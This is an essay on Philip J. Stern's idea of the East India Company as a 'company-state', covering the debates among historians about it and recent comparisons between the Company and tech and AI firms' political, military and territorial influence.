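# Philip J. Stern's "company-state" and its application to tech and AI firms

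## Stern's argument that the East India Company governed from early on

The English East India Company was a group of London merchants and investors that held the English monopoly on trade with Asia from 1600. In the later eighteenth century, it came to rule Bengal and then much of India. Philip J. Stern, a historian at Duke University, argues that the Company was a government long before it had an empire. He calls it a "company-state", a trading corporation that also governs. He made the case at length in *The Company-State* (2011) and extended it to Britain's other colonising corporations in *Empire, Incorporated* (2023).

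A corporation, then as now, was a body that the law treated as one person. It outlived its members, could own property and go to court, and made rules for itself. Few corporations in 1600 were firms in the modern sense; towns, universities, guilds and religious houses were also corporations. A ruler or legislature created a corporation by granting it a charter, which listed its rights. According to the encyclopaedia article *Colonization and Companies*, the overseas companies' charters generally included rights to wage war, conduct diplomacy, control commerce and administer settlements.

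The joint-stock company was newer than the "regulated" company, such as the Levant Company, in which each merchant paid for his own trade and shared only the chartered rights, some facilities and diplomatic representation. A joint-stock company pooled capital from investors who held transferable shares. This raised more money, kept it invested for longer, and made the risks of Asian trade bearable when the passage took about five months each way. Sovereignty is recognised authority to govern people and territory by making law, judging, taxing, and waging war or making peace. Stern and the older histories disagree about whether a company of traders could hold sovereignty, and from when.

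Historians agree on the outline of the Company's history. Elizabeth I granted the first charter in 1600. A rival English company appeared in 1698, and the two merged in 1709. In June 1757 the Company's troops under Robert Clive defeated the nawab (provincial governor) of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, the overlord of much of India, granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Parliament tightened its control from 1773, and the Company stopped trading in 1833. The British government took over the administration of India in 1858, and the Company was dissolved in 1874.

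### The account Stern revises

Stern notes that people have dated the British Empire in India to the Battle of Plassey since soon after it was fought. In the usual account, a commercial firm acquired a province and had to become a ruler, though it had neither meant to rule nor been built for it. Contemporaries found the result grotesque. William Bolts, a former employee of the Company, wrote in 1772 of the folly of giving "a body of mere traders" unlimited sovereign authority, and Adam Smith called the arrangement a "strange absurdity".

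In 1833 the historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay called it "strange, very strange" that the East India Company, a joint-stock society of traders, should have charge of a larger population, a larger clear revenue and a larger army than the British government managed directly. Judging by its constitution, he thought, it seemed as unfit for empire as the Merchant Tailors' Company, a London guild, or the New River Company, which piped water into the city. This is strange only if a company is by nature a trading body, in which case its empire must be an accident. The historian J. R. Seeley later described that accident as a "fit of absence of mind".

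Edmund Burke said in 1788 that the Company was "a state in the disguise of a merchant". This is less obviously a story of accident, since a disguise is usually deliberate, but it rests on the same division between merchants and states. If the Company was really a state, its trading must have been a disguise. Stern borrowed Burke's phrase for the title of his introduction, but much of the book in effect argues that there was no disguise. A seventeenth-century corporation could trade and govern openly, and observers at the time had words for this.

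Modern scholarship had maintained the division less explicitly. In a review of the book, Peers (2012) points out that historians such as Holden Furber and K. N. Chaudhuri had reconstructed the Company's early commerce in great detail, but their works implied that questions of sovereignty were absent or secondary before Plassey. Historians interested in sovereignty studied the Atlantic colonies instead. As a result, the empire in the west was treated as territorial and the empire in the east as commercial, and different specialists studied each.

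### How the argument runs

Stern starts from the idea that being a corporation meant governing people. A chartered town had a council that governed its inhabitants, and guilds and universities ruled their members. The Company's founding charter fits this pattern, since it gave the Company liberty to "make laws and impose penalties on offenders" as long as the laws were not contrary to those of England. Stern compares colonial governors and their councils to "manorial lords", who could dispose of land, administer justice, exact fines and control the people on their estates. The Massachusetts Bay Company never traded much, but it governed its colony almost to the end of the seventeenth century, and historians have seldom found that unnatural.

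Stern argues that England's national state was still forming, so it did not yet exist as a state that owned all sovereignty and merely lent some of it out. Several bodies held authority over the same people and places at once, an arrangement that historians call layered sovereignty. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, follows the view that when Jean Bodin in 1576 and Thomas Hobbes in the next century insisted that sovereignty could not be divided, they were prescribing a remedy for a world of competing authorities rather than describing the one they lived in. Authority was also layered in India, where the Nizam of Hyderabad, as Peers observes, was formally second in the Mughal hierarchy but in many ways acted as an independent ruler.

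This is why Stern objects to calling the early Company "state-like", "semi-sovereign" or "quasi-governmental". Each term implies that it fell short of a fully formed national state, whereas he proposes to treat it as a body politic "on its own terms". *The company-state and sovereignty*, a commentary from Whites Writing Whiteness, a research project on southern Africa, goes further and holds that the charters conveyed statehood itself, as the period understood it. Stern's argument may not need that claim, since several bodies could have shared in governing without every one of them being a state.

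The Company also drew its authority from both English charters and grants from Asian rulers. The most valuable of these grants was the Mughal *farman*, an imperial order conferring privileges. The directors in London used each source of authority against the other. They told their agents to take any *farman* in the name of the English East India Company, not the English nation, so that the Company rather than the government at home would have jurisdiction over the English in Asia. When the Company sent an embassy to the Mughal court in 1715, its officials at Bombay insisted that no *farman* would be acceptable unless it barred Britons without a Company licence from living in Mughal territory, which would have made the emperor enforce an English monopoly against English subjects.

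Stern adds that the Company's leaders had thought about what they were doing. In 1682 the directors wrote that revenue was "essential to all Governments", and treated it as the goal of politics, distinct from profit, the goal of commerce. In December 1687 they told their officers at Madras to establish a "Politie of civil and military power", with revenue to match, that would found a lasting English dominion in India. Stern (2008) took the title *'A Politie of Civill & Military Power'* from this phrase. In another letter, which Srivastava dates to 1689, the directors wrote that revenue "must make us a nation in India". Without it, they thought, they were only a large number of interlopers (unlicensed traders) who happened to share a royal charter.

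Historians knew these letters long before Stern. *Consolidation of the English East India Company*, a chapter from a history written while Britain still ruled India, quotes both the "Politie" letter and the one about becoming a nation, and already dismisses the idea that the Indian empire was an unforeseeable marvel. But its author read the letters as signs of an appetite for dominion, credited the Company of the 1690s with no more than "elementary local self-government", and judged that its policy up to about 1700 had "remained strictly commercial" because every settlement served trade. Stern reads the same letters as the correspondence of a government already at work, so much of the dispute is about how to classify evidence that both sides accept.

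If Stern is right, Plassey gave an existing government much more to govern. Concerning History's *Getting with the Times* describes this as a change in the quantity of governance, not its kind. In the book's conclusion, Stern also reinterprets Seeley's "absence of mind" as "the hard ideological work of the emerging modern state to forget" that the empire had grown from a different sort of body politic. Raianu (2025), who calls the book a landmark, notes that it ends in the early nineteenth century, as a centralising national state began to take control of the empire.

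### What the Company did before 1757

Stern's argument rests mainly on what the Company did, which is stronger evidence than its letters about polity and revenue alone. *The Company-State* covers Company activities ranging from tax collection and public health to war-making and colonial plantation.

The Company settled and governed St Helena, a South Atlantic island where ships in the Asian trade stopped. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the Company only traded, and Stern had already used the island to argue that it governed in an earlier article, *Politics and Ideology in the Early East India Company-State* (2007). Bennett's *Caribbean plantation economies as colonial models* describes how the Company tried in the 1680s to build a plantation economy there modelled on Barbados. That attempt is part of the history of English colonisation in the Atlantic, where historians had already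 been looking for sovereignty.

In 1687 the Company set up an incorporated town council at Madras, modelled on Plymouth's, with a mayor and twelve aldermen. The aldermen began to resent the governor's authority, much as aldermen in England might have. Company officials there also decreed who could carry an umbrella, a mark of rank. The Company executed people at St Helena and ran admiralty courts that could seize the property of British subjects. Its critics in England cited both as proof that it was undermining the supremacy of Parliament. Their complaint is useful evidence for Stern because people with no wish to flatter the Company were attacking it for governing.

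The Company governed both money and morals. *Alcohol and the Ambivalence of the Early English East India Company-State* (Stern, 2021) shows that the Company earned revenue from drink but also worried that it caused disorder, and responded with tavern licences and taxes. The Company was also concerned with religion, and Stern devotes a chapter of the book to Protestantism and piety. From 1677 the Company could mint its own money. Peers notes that the imagery on the coins drew on several authorities. The Company used the coins to assert its right to rule, but their imagery also showed that this right had more than one source.

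In his account of the Company's diplomacy, Stern describes at length the embassy that John Surman led to the emperor Farrukhsiyar. It left Patna in May 1715 with 160 wagons, 1,200 porters, a trumpeter, and a clockmaker to look after the clocks it had brought as presents. Surman made nineteen requests. Some were commercial, for free passage and relief from customs. Others sought powers of government: confirmation of the right to mint rupees at Madras, permanent revenue and police rights over the towns around Calcutta, and exemption from the demands of local Mughal officials. He later added the right to punish the emperor's own subjects for crimes within the Company's jurisdiction in Bengal. The envoys also considered renaming Calcutta after Farrukhsiyar, but dropped the idea because the name might give him grounds to post officials there or tax the place. The Company had to request these powers,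 with lavish gifts, from a ruler who kept its ambassador waiting nearly two years. The *farman*, or imperial decree, came in 1717.

The Company's power over other Englishmen was argued most fully in a London court. In 1682 it took action against Thomas Sandys, an interloper whose ship the Admiralty had stopped on the Thames at the Company's request. Sandys did not deny that he meant to sail east, but argued that the common law entitled him to because a charter for a monopoly was void. The Company replied that it, and not the crown, maintained the forts, soldiers and diplomacy that made trade with Asia possible. The defence answered that a company with such responsibilities was "a sort of republic for the management of trade" and altered the constitution of England. Both sides therefore described the Company as something that governed, which supports Stern's argument. The judgment supports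 it less, because the court found for the Company on the ground that the king alone had power over this trade, as he did over war and peace.

### Bombay

Bombay is the clearest example of this layered authority, because the Company became both its sovereign and the king's tenant there. Charles II acquired the island from Portugal in 1661 under his marriage contract with Catherine of Braganza. It was poor, malarial and surrounded by regional conflict, and in 1668 he granted it to the Company for a rent of £10 a year. The grant gave the Company "the direct, full and absolute Dominion, and Sovereignty" over the port and island. According to Srivastava, this was the first of the Company's charters to mention sovereignty.

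The Company set about governing Bombay. By the end of 1672 G. Wilcox was writing about the establishment of English law on the island. In 1674 the directors thought Bombay might be "settled in the way of a colony", and a decade later they announced that it would be the principal seat of their power as well as of their trade. The everyday records are like those of any small government. In May 1694 the authorities licensed John Wright to sell punch and liquor, and in August they sent an order to every tavern and victualling house on the island. Over the following decades Bombay acquired a church and dockyards, and in 1753 it became one of four presidencies, the Company's chief seats of government in Asia.

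Its authority there was always open to challenge. In 1683 the garrison rebelled under Richard Keigwin and held Bombay for about a year in the king's name instead of the Company's, so the rebels, at least, thought the difference mattered. The Company already had English authority to mint coins, but Surman later asked Farrukhsiyar for the right to coin at Bombay, so it evidently thought a Mughal grant was worth having as well.

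### Where the argument is open to attack

The obvious weak point in Stern's argument is the Company's lack of strength. While the directors were writing about dominion for all time, they went to war with the Mughal Empire and lost. James II authorised the Company's governor to make war and peace in India, and Sir John Child had orders to exact reprisals for injuries from Mughal officials. The expedition to Bengal failed completely, and the Company's agents had to abandon their posts temporarily. At Bombay, where the garrison reportedly had fifteen European soldiers and an untrained militia, a fleet allied to the Mughals shut the governor up in his castle. Child died in 1690. The emperor Aurangzeb then announced that he had received a humble petition from the English and had mercifully pardoned them. The directors indignantly denied sending one.

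Stern knows this history well. He later edited a soldier's diary of the siege of Bombay with Margaret Hunt, and the second half of *The Company-State* opens with the crisis in Asia after 1688. He can fairly reply that states lose wars too, and that his claim concerns authority more than strength. That answers the point about the fifteen soldiers, but it is less convincing on the pardon. Sovereignty needs recognition, and Aurangzeb, then the Company's most powerful neighbour in India, recognised it only as a set of offenders who had begged forgiveness, a much lower status than the Company claimed for itself.

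The Company's dependence on the English state also limited its autonomy. Peers, who admires the book, stresses that pirates, interlopers and European rivals soon exhausted the Company's resources, and that each appeal to the Admiralty for protection reduced its autonomy. Srivastava repeats the view that neither crown nor Parliament could simply revoke the sovereign grants in the charter. But in 1693 the Company failed to pay a five per cent duty on its stock, forfeited its charter, and got it back only on terms that let the government end it at three years' notice. Five years later Parliament authorised a rival company in return for a loan of two million pounds. Stern interprets such episodes as Parliament imposing a newer idea of supreme authority on an older and looser constitution. That is plausible, and it supports his case that the Company needed subduing. But it also means that the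 autonomy he describes was at its height for a fairly short time, in the decades before 1688.

The reviewer for Concerning History worries instead about Stern's sources. Stern works largely from the Company's own charters and correspondence, and the reviewer thinks he usually takes officials at their word without checking whether they acted accordingly. For example, he presents the Company's massive bribes to members of Parliament as normal business practice for the period, comparable to presents at the Mughal court. The reviewer notes that this defence did not convince people even then. The reviewer concedes that a study of how the Company understood itself can rely on such letters. The objection applies when readers take the book for a general history of how the Company ruled and what its subjects got from it.

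McCord (2026) challenges Stern's argument most directly. *The Imperial State, Politics, and the Transformation of Bombay c.1665-1750* argues that Bombay "was always seen as a part of the English/British imperial state" and never belonged to an overlapping but distinct company-state. In McCord's account, the Company's directors and employees took part in the same political quarrels that divided the rest of the empire, and its archive records those quarrels rather than the settled intentions of one institution. Srivastava raises a different objection, that the Company's sovereignty remained delegated until the conquest of Bengal.

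The £10 rent and the garrison's rebellion in the king's name both fit McCord's reading. But a couple of years after the Sandys trial, the directors held that the sovereignty of crown and Parliament extended "no farther than" England, Wales and the town of Berwick-upon-Tweed. On that view Bombay was not part of the English state, so "always" is too strong. McCord could answer that this was the opinion of one faction, in the years when Sir Josiah Child dominated the Company's affairs. If so, the company-state was a position that some of the Company's leaders argued for and others resisted. That is a smaller claim than Stern's, but it still differs greatly from the view that the traders became rulers by accident.

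## From chartered companies to modern corporations

The East India Company was the most powerful of many corporations in the British Empire. In *Empire, Incorporated*, Stern follows hundreds that settled land, traded, lent money, moved migrants or laid cables there, along with many that tried and failed. Saksena (2024), in *Encounters with Books from Other Disciplines*, notes that listing them takes a separate six-page index. Stern starts with the Tudor voyages of discovery and ends with the Falklands War of 1982. Until that war, according to Australian Book Review's *The state as sleeping partner* (2023), the Falkland Islands Company controlled nearly half the land in the islands.

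Stern uses the term "venture colonialism" for colonisation that private investors planned, financed and ran through corporations. These investors believed that private enterprise did "the public business of empire" best, a view Stern finds expressed across four centuries. Crowcroft observes in *World for Sale* that joint stock let members of the English middle classes take part without leaving home. It also kept them at a distance from what their money funded. Patel (2023), in *Crony Capitalism, 16th-Century Style*, quotes Stern's phrase for this, "a kind of limited moral liability" for violence in faraway places.

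Raianu stresses that nobody ever resolved whether, in law, such a corporation extended the ruler's power, checked it, or was "a sovereign power unto itself". In *Empire Incorporated*, a CBHA review for Canadian business historians, Helen Dewar describes two rival views from the eighteenth century. On one view, a corporation was an artificial person, so a higher power such as the Crown had to create it. On the other, it was a contract among its members and therefore autonomous, and the Crown merely gave it a legal status.

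Companies claimed to be public bodies or private persons, whichever suited them. Most English colonies in North America forbade private persons to make treaties with indigenous peoples, so companies there, as Saksena explains, cited their royal charters and claimed public status. In India, the East India Company acted as a private person when it acquired offices such as *zamindar* (holder of a right to a share of the land's produce) and *diwan*, which normally went to individuals, often by descent. When Parliament proposed to regulate the Company, its defenders called that an attack on private property. But when a raja sued for his territory and private assets after the Company invaded his state in 1834, the court ruled against him because the Company was a form of government, according to What I Just Read's *Empire, Incorporated by Philip J. Stern* (2025), a blogger's notes on the book.

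### Raising money on a promise

Promoters often began with little more than a plan. In 1571 Sir Thomas Smith proposed to settle the Ards Peninsula in Ireland under a royal patent, which granted him rights that he divided into shares. Shareholders could settle there or stay in England and collect rent, and soldiers would get land in return for defending it. Local people drove the settlers out and killed Smith's son, but other promoters still copied the scheme. Humphrey Gilbert, who held a patent for whatever lands he might discover, granted others land and mining rights in places he did not control.

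Later promoters refined the method by raising capital against rights they expected to get, obtaining a charter at home or a grant from a ruler abroad, and then using each to get more of the other. The East India Company's directors had played English charters and Mughal *farmans* against each other in much the same way.

In the nineteenth century, the Red Sea Telegraph Company negotiated a concession from the Ottoman government for a line connecting Alexandria to Aden and Karachi. Stern writes that the British Treasury then seemed compelled to keep the company from failing. It guaranteed investors a return of 4.5 per cent whether or not the cable worked, which cost £36,000 a year (4.5 per cent of £800,000). The line soon broke and, by Stern's account, never sent a message.

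Indian railway companies got similar terms. The East Indian Railway deposited £1 million of its capital with the East India Company in return for guaranteed interest of 5 per cent. Its supporters argued that private enterprise was the best way to do business in a country they thought corrupt, but they also wanted the state to provide subsidies, land and powers over people.

Guarantees like these are hard to reconcile with Stern's conclusion that the empire was "never fully owned or operated by Britain as such". He notes, for example, that although "Britain" might be said to own nearly two-thirds of the world's telegraph network, British and colonial authorities owned or ran only 3 per cent. Satia (2025), in *The Scholarly Business of Corporations and Slavery*, objects that this separates Britain from its companies. Members of Parliament invested in them, and the government repeatedly bailed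 them out. In Satia's view, the companies were state bodies through which Britain governed at a distance, and Stern has dropped the hybrid of company and state that he described so well in his first book.

The Red Sea guarantee is good evidence for Satia because it shows the Treasury was involved enough to pay the investors. But Satia defines the "state" so broadly that a quarrel between the Company and Parliament becomes a difference of priorities within one government. That makes it hard to explain why they fought so bitterly over which of them owned Bengal.

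### What registration changed

Until the mid-nineteenth century, promoters generally needed a charter from the Crown or an act of Parliament to form a corporation. From 1844 Parliament passed a series of laws, culminating in the Companies Act of 1862, that let them register a company with a new official, the Registrar of Joint Stock Companies. The laws also limited shareholders' liability for the company's debts and set out how to wind a company up. Incorporation had become, in Stern's words, "a bureaucratic process not a political one", at least in theory. The East India Company, which governed India, had introduced registration there in 1850 and limited liability in 1857.

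Stern thinks this changed less than one might expect. Registered companies could still get special privileges from governments abroad. The British Honduras Company, registered in 1858 to log mahogany, developed plantations and recruited settlers from the United States to work them. In 1888 the Mexican Land and Colonization Company obtained rights in Baja California by buying an American company that already held concessions from the Mexican government. It soon set up a bank and railway and telegraph companies.

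Charters also survived. The Crown approved at least 267 between 1844 and 1914, only about seventy fewer than in the previous six centuries. The total overstates their importance to business because it includes charities and learned societies, which wanted the prestige. Stern's better evidence is that companies commonly registered first and sought a royal charter afterwards, a practice Dewar describes. The North Borneo Company became a model for corporate colonies in Africa. What I Just Read quotes Stern's description of Borneo as "in theory an independent state", which the company governed in the name of the sultans of Brunei and Sulu while Britain managed its external affairs. The company raised money by selling licences for opium and alcohol.

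Raianu is not satisfied with how *Empire, Incorporated* treats the shift to modern corporations. The book mentions the 1862 Act and then proceeds as if little had changed in substance, whereas *The Company-State* ended with the eclipse of layered sovereignty and, as Raianu reads it, with corporations turning from bodies politic into purely commercial enterprises. Raianu asks how the law of incorporation developed in Britain generally and how it affected economic life outside the empire. Raianu also wants more on rulers such as the sultans, described in the review as "brokers, guarantors, and alibis" in the traffic in sovereignty.

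Raianu has a point, and Stern's choice of cases strengthens it. A charter could give a corporation the power to govern people, whereas registration only created the corporation. A registered company that wanted to govern had to get that authority separately, from a sultan, a foreign government or the Crown, and most never tried. Stern follows the ones that did, so he finds continuity. He is right about what those companies did abroad, but being a corporation no longer implied governing anyone, and the ordinary modern firm descends from the registered company.

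The Hudson's Bay Company went through this change. It had governed a large part of what is now Canada under a charter of 1670. In the late 1860s it gave up its territorial rights and carried on as a trading company.

### When the Company claimed power as its own

Stern leaves open whether a corporation could hold sovereignty in its own right. Swati Srivastava, a scholar of international relations, studied what the East India Company's leaders thought about this question and found that their view changed. Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* draws on the records of all 16,740 meetings that the Company's directors and shareholders held between 1678 and 1795.

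Srivastava counted a discussion whenever Company sovereignty was an agenda item. A search for the word "sovereignty" would have missed much of the evidence, because the term was not yet well established. Srivastava found that the directors usually used the language of "rights" to claim authority. Between 1750 and 1775 the discussions cluster around peace agreements with European rivals and the grant of the *diwani* in 1765. They peak in 1773, when Parliament passed an act to regulate the Company.

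Srivastava concludes that the Company at first treated its authority as a privilege delegated by the Crown, and later by Parliament, but claimed it as its own right after the conquest of Bengal. Srivastava traces the change to war, and especially to peace negotiations, in which the Company had to state its claims against those of Indian rulers and other Europeans. In 1698 the directors petitioned Parliament to protect their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in the petitions of the early 1770s they spoke only of rights. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country", and did not mention any delegation of that sovereignty.

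In 1769, a century after the king had granted Bombay to the Company, the Crown asked the Company for a share of its authority. It wanted the commander of a royal ship bound for India to have a vote in the Company's councils there, and the discussion was about which powers the Company might properly "give the crown". The directors refused the vote but let the officer take part in deliberations about war and peace, though only when the king's forces were involved.

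Much of Srivastava's account supports Stern. Directors in London as well as officials in India claimed sovereignty for the Company, so it is hard to describe them as accidental or unwilling sovereigns. But Srivastava dates the full claim to after Plassey, whereas Stern finds a confident government in the 1680s. If Srivastava is right, the conquest of Bengal also changed the basis on which the Company claimed to govern.

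Stern could answer with the directors' statement in the 1680s that English sovereignty stopped at Berwick, which already sounds like a claim to independent authority. Srivastava quotes it too, but thinks the Company still needed Mughal permission. The evidence from language also has limits. The published counts start in 1750, so the contrast with earlier decades rests on a reading of particular documents. When a new bill threatened the Company in 1783, the directors returned to the older wording and complained of losing their "rights and privileges". Any owner also speaks of "rights" when the government threatens his property, so the talk of 1773 may partly be a business defending its assets, though that would not explain why the Crown had asked the directors for a vote.

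### From one company to a class of company-states

Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman, who also study international relations, extended Stern's term "company-state" from one company to a class of companies. They did so in a book, *Outsourcing Empire*, and an article, *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, both published in 2020. They credit Stern and other historians with showing that these companies were political actors, but complain that the historians usually study companies one at a time and seldom compare them.

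In their definition, a company-state held a trade monopoly and sovereign powers under a charter from a monarch or legislature. Merchants and investors owned it, and profit was its "overriding goal". Their main examples are the English and Dutch East India Companies, the Dutch West India Company and the Hudson's Bay Company.

Phillips and Sharman attribute the rise of these companies to the weakness of European rulers. The English and Dutch governments wanted a share of distant trade but could not afford to pursue it themselves. Authority at home was already layered, so granting sovereign powers to a company was not a radical change. A monopoly on the trade rewarded investors for their risk, and their capital let a company pay for its own forts and ships. Company directors could also control agents overseas better than a royal government could, though still not very well. The French, Portuguese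 and Danish monarchies tried to copy the model but failed, according to Phillips and Sharman, because they would not leave management to the investors or protect their capital.

Company-states declined for several reasons. A company could run ports and sea routes at a profit, but governing large populations and fighting bigger wars cost more than trade brought in. By the later eighteenth century, European states had the money and forces to rule overseas directly, so they needed companies less. Ideas also changed, according to a review of the book in Connections. British political economists drew a sharper line between government and the market, which let critics fault the East India Company both as a government and as a business. When states chartered a new generation of companies in the late nineteenth century, they kept war and diplomacy for themselves. According to London Review of Books'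 *Outsourcing Empire*, a former vice-admiral who ran the German New Guinea Company (1885–1899) took offence when German naval officers would not salute him because he worked for a private company.

The same review finds a tension between the importance Phillips and Sharman claim for company-states and the weakness of most of them. Six in ten of the men the Royal African Company sent to Africa died in their first year, and in 1727 the kingdom of Dahomey expelled the company from its fort at Whydah. Phillips and Sharman can reply that weakness was part of how the companies worked. Blumlo (2022) explains in *Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman, Outsourcing Empire* that the companies survived by adapting to local rulers and allies, and that Europeans had no decisive military advantage. This is a fair defence of the East India companies but a weaker one of the Atlantic companies, which had the same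 institutions and mostly did badly.

Phillips and Sharman define the company-state slightly differently from Stern. They call company-states hybrids of state and corporation or, in a phrase quoted in Connections, "syncretic Frankenstein monsters". For Stern, governing was part of what a seventeenth-century corporation did, so a company-state did not combine two kinds of body. Phillips and Sharman know that the line between public and private came later, but their definition depends on it. Relying on that line gives them a class with clear limits, which Stern's hundreds of corporations do not have.

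The difference matters most for the nineteenth century. Stern treats the North Borneo Company as part of a continuous history because it governed a territory and raised revenue from it. Phillips and Sharman consider the companies of that period feeble imitations of earlier ones because the governments that chartered them no longer let them fight or negotiate independently.

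## State-like powers attributed to tech and AI firms

Stern has long been wary of comparisons between the Company and modern firms. In *The English East India Company and the Modern Corporation* (2016), a law review article, he surveyed how other writers, especially scholars of law and business, had interpreted the Company's history. A screenwriter had recently likened the Company to the CIA, the NSA and a giant multinational all in one. Stern thought such connections had "become all things to all people, stretched almost to the point of breaking", and the writers disagreed about what a comparison with the Company meant.

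His later chapter on the Company and the modern corporation, *The Google of its Time?* (2019), focuses more on law. Stern argues that a multinational is a political actor, and that both national and international law have to deal with its jurisdiction and its "sovereign ambitions". The Company's history can help with that problem even if Google is nothing like the Company.

In an interview with the podcast Chasing Leviathan, Stern called for treating history as "genealogy, not analogy", meaning that a descendant inherits something from its ancestors but has since mixed with much else. He cited the philosopher and former East India Company administrator John Stuart Mill, who argued that a company's directors were better qualified to run India than legislators who represented a small town in northern England. Stern hears "very similar themes" when Silicon Valley companies testify to Congress.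 He added that the two cases are not the same, but that both raise the question of where a company's autonomy should end.

Stern seems to have said nothing publicly about AI. Duke University's *History Faculty Database* lists nothing on AI under his representative publications or research interests, and his remark about Congress was about Silicon Valley in general.

Other people have compared the Company with AI firms, and the most enthusiastic of them do not mention Stern. In June 2026, Terzi and Marcuzzi's *Musk as a monopolist* compared the Company with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite business, which also contains his AI venture. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, compared the Company with AI firms in *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), a Bloomberg column that ThePrint carried in July. In August, William Dalrymple, who wrote a popular history of the Company,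 argued in a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next, that technology firms had begun "to take on the attributes of sovereign states".

Two historians who do name Stern, Joshua Ehrlich and Quinn Slobodian, are much more sceptical. In *The East India Company and the Politics of Knowledge*, Ehrlich cites Stern's 2019 chapter for its cautions about structural analogies. He also lists Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* among the popular histories that risk overstating the likeness.

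### Armed force

Every list of the Company's powers includes its army, but writers differ on its size. Mukunda gives an undated figure of 260,000 and Dalrymple gives 200,000 by 1803, and both say the army was about twice the size of Britain's. Srivastava, writing in ProMarket, says only that by 1800 the Company used a larger military force than England's. Mukunda adds that the soldiers swore their oath to the Company, not the Crown.

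No technology firm has an army like the East India Company's. Dalrymple and Mukunda point instead to military contracts. The Pentagon has awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for AI development. Palantir, a data-analysis company, holds a $1.3 billion contract for the Pentagon's AI targeting programme. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels in a new Reserve unit. Dalrymple thinks this puts them ahead of the Company's men, who had to buy their way into Parliament. But Reserve officers get their rank from the army and take its orders, so the commissions are better evidence that the state is recruiting executives than that executives are gaining an army. The contracts make these firms arms suppliers. Even when Anthropic refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, it was setting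 a condition of sale, as a supplier can. That refusal is now the subject of a dispute with the Pentagon.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is a more difficult case. After Russian strikes destroyed Ukraine's ground networks in 2022, Starlink carried frontline communications and helped to control drones and correct artillery fire. Accounts differ on what Musk then did. According to Dalrymple, he declined to enable coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian naval drone operation. Terzi and Marcuzzi also say that he refused to switch the service on. But in the forum *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), Alina Utrata writes that Musk "disabled" access to thwart a planned counteroffensive, and Erin Lockwood writes that he cut off the Ukrainian military.

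A naval raid and a counteroffensive may not be the same operation, so some of these writers could be describing different events. It matters which version is true, because refusing to extend coverage leaves an army where it was, while cutting off coverage takes away something soldiers already rely on. In every version, though, a company's owner decided whether a state at war could use the company's communications in a particular place. Dalrymple compares this to the Company's directors deciding whether to fight, befriend or bribe the nawab of Bengal. The resemblance is partial, because the directors could order a war as well as prevent one, whereas Musk could stop a Ukrainian attack but had no forces to launch one.

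### Diplomacy and legislatures

The Company negotiated treaties and ran its own diplomatic service. The nearest modern counterpart in these essays is the 2026 G7 summit in France, where executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders. Mukunda writes that the leaders treated the executives like peers, and argues that this left less power for the people who represent everyone else.

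Mukunda concedes that the executives came by invitation. That alone does not rule out the comparison, since the Company's envoy Surman also went to the Mughal court as a petitioner. But Surman obtained a *farman*, whereas Mukunda mentions no agreement that the AI executives signed or authority that they gained. Attending a summit shows that governments consider a company important, but not that they recognise it as a party to treaties.

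The resemblance is much closer in domestic politics. According to Dalrymple, the Company was caught in 1693 using its shares to buy influence with members of Parliament and ministers, and then turned to backing friendly candidates. The largest technology firms spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025 and retain roughly one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. Mukunda cites the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, on which AI billionaires spent more than $29 million. AI firms or their executives backed different candidates, and the winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda still counts the race as a display of power, because every politician now knows what the industry is willing to spend. He may be right, but by that reasoning the industry gains power whether its candidates win or lose.

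Historical figures for the Company's financial ties to Parliament also conflict. Dalrymple says that about 40 per cent of the House of Commons held Company stock at the time of its financial crisis in 1772. Mukunda says that nearly a quarter of members in the 1770s either held stock or drew the Company's pay. Mukunda's category is wider and his number smaller, so they can hardly both be right about the same Parliament, and neither writer gives a source. The exact share matters less because holding stock did not determine how a member voted. Stern says in the Chasing Leviathan interview that there were shareholders on both sides when Parliament debated what to do about the Company's conquests, and that they had the same argument again at shareholders' meetings.

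Buying influence over a legislature is also the least state-like power on the list. Businesses do it because they don't make the law themselves. It supports comparing AI firms to the Company as a business with a great deal at stake in politics, but not as a government.

### Territory

Technology firms can be compared to the East India Company even though they have conquered nothing, because the Company did not acquire Madras by conquest. According to The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025), Francis Day of the Company obtained a strip of coast there in the late 1630s through a grant from the local chieftain. In return for tribute, the Company could build a fortified settlement, exempt from local taxes, and govern it. A modern firm could seek territory in the same way.

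Some tech firms have asked for state-like powers. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed "Innovation Zones", an idea from a cryptocurrency millionaire. A technology company that bought at least 78 square miles and invested $1 billion could have imposed its own taxes and set up courts and school districts. Maha Rafi Atal recounts in the introduction to the forum by Atal and colleagues that the plan met an instant backlash and the governor soon backed down. Atal also describes Musk's plans to incorporate the land around SpaceX's operations in Texas as a company town, Starbase. According to documents promoting it, such a town would appoint its own environmental regulators and shield the company from lawsuits by people who do not live there.

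Starbase is a better example for Stern's purposes than its size suggests, because towns were corporations long before businesses were. In the interview he tells his students to look for power in local matters such as who can get a library card. But an American town gets its powers from a state legislature and remains subject to state and federal law. The Company's sovereignty at Bombay was also granted by a higher authority, the king, but that grant was for "absolute Dominion", and London was months away by sea. Nevada's zones, which the state dropped, would have come closer to a company-state than Starbase does.

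Other technology entrepreneurs want to leave the state's authority altogether. Praxis, a venture that hopes to found a self-governing community, tried and failed to buy Greenland. The summary of a discussion between Stern and Slobodian on New Books Network's *Empires, States, Corporations* contrasts the companies Stern studies, which sought legitimacy from governments, with the entrepreneurs Slobodian describes, who want to escape them. The difference is serious because it was charters and *farmans* that turned the Company's possession of land into authority over people.

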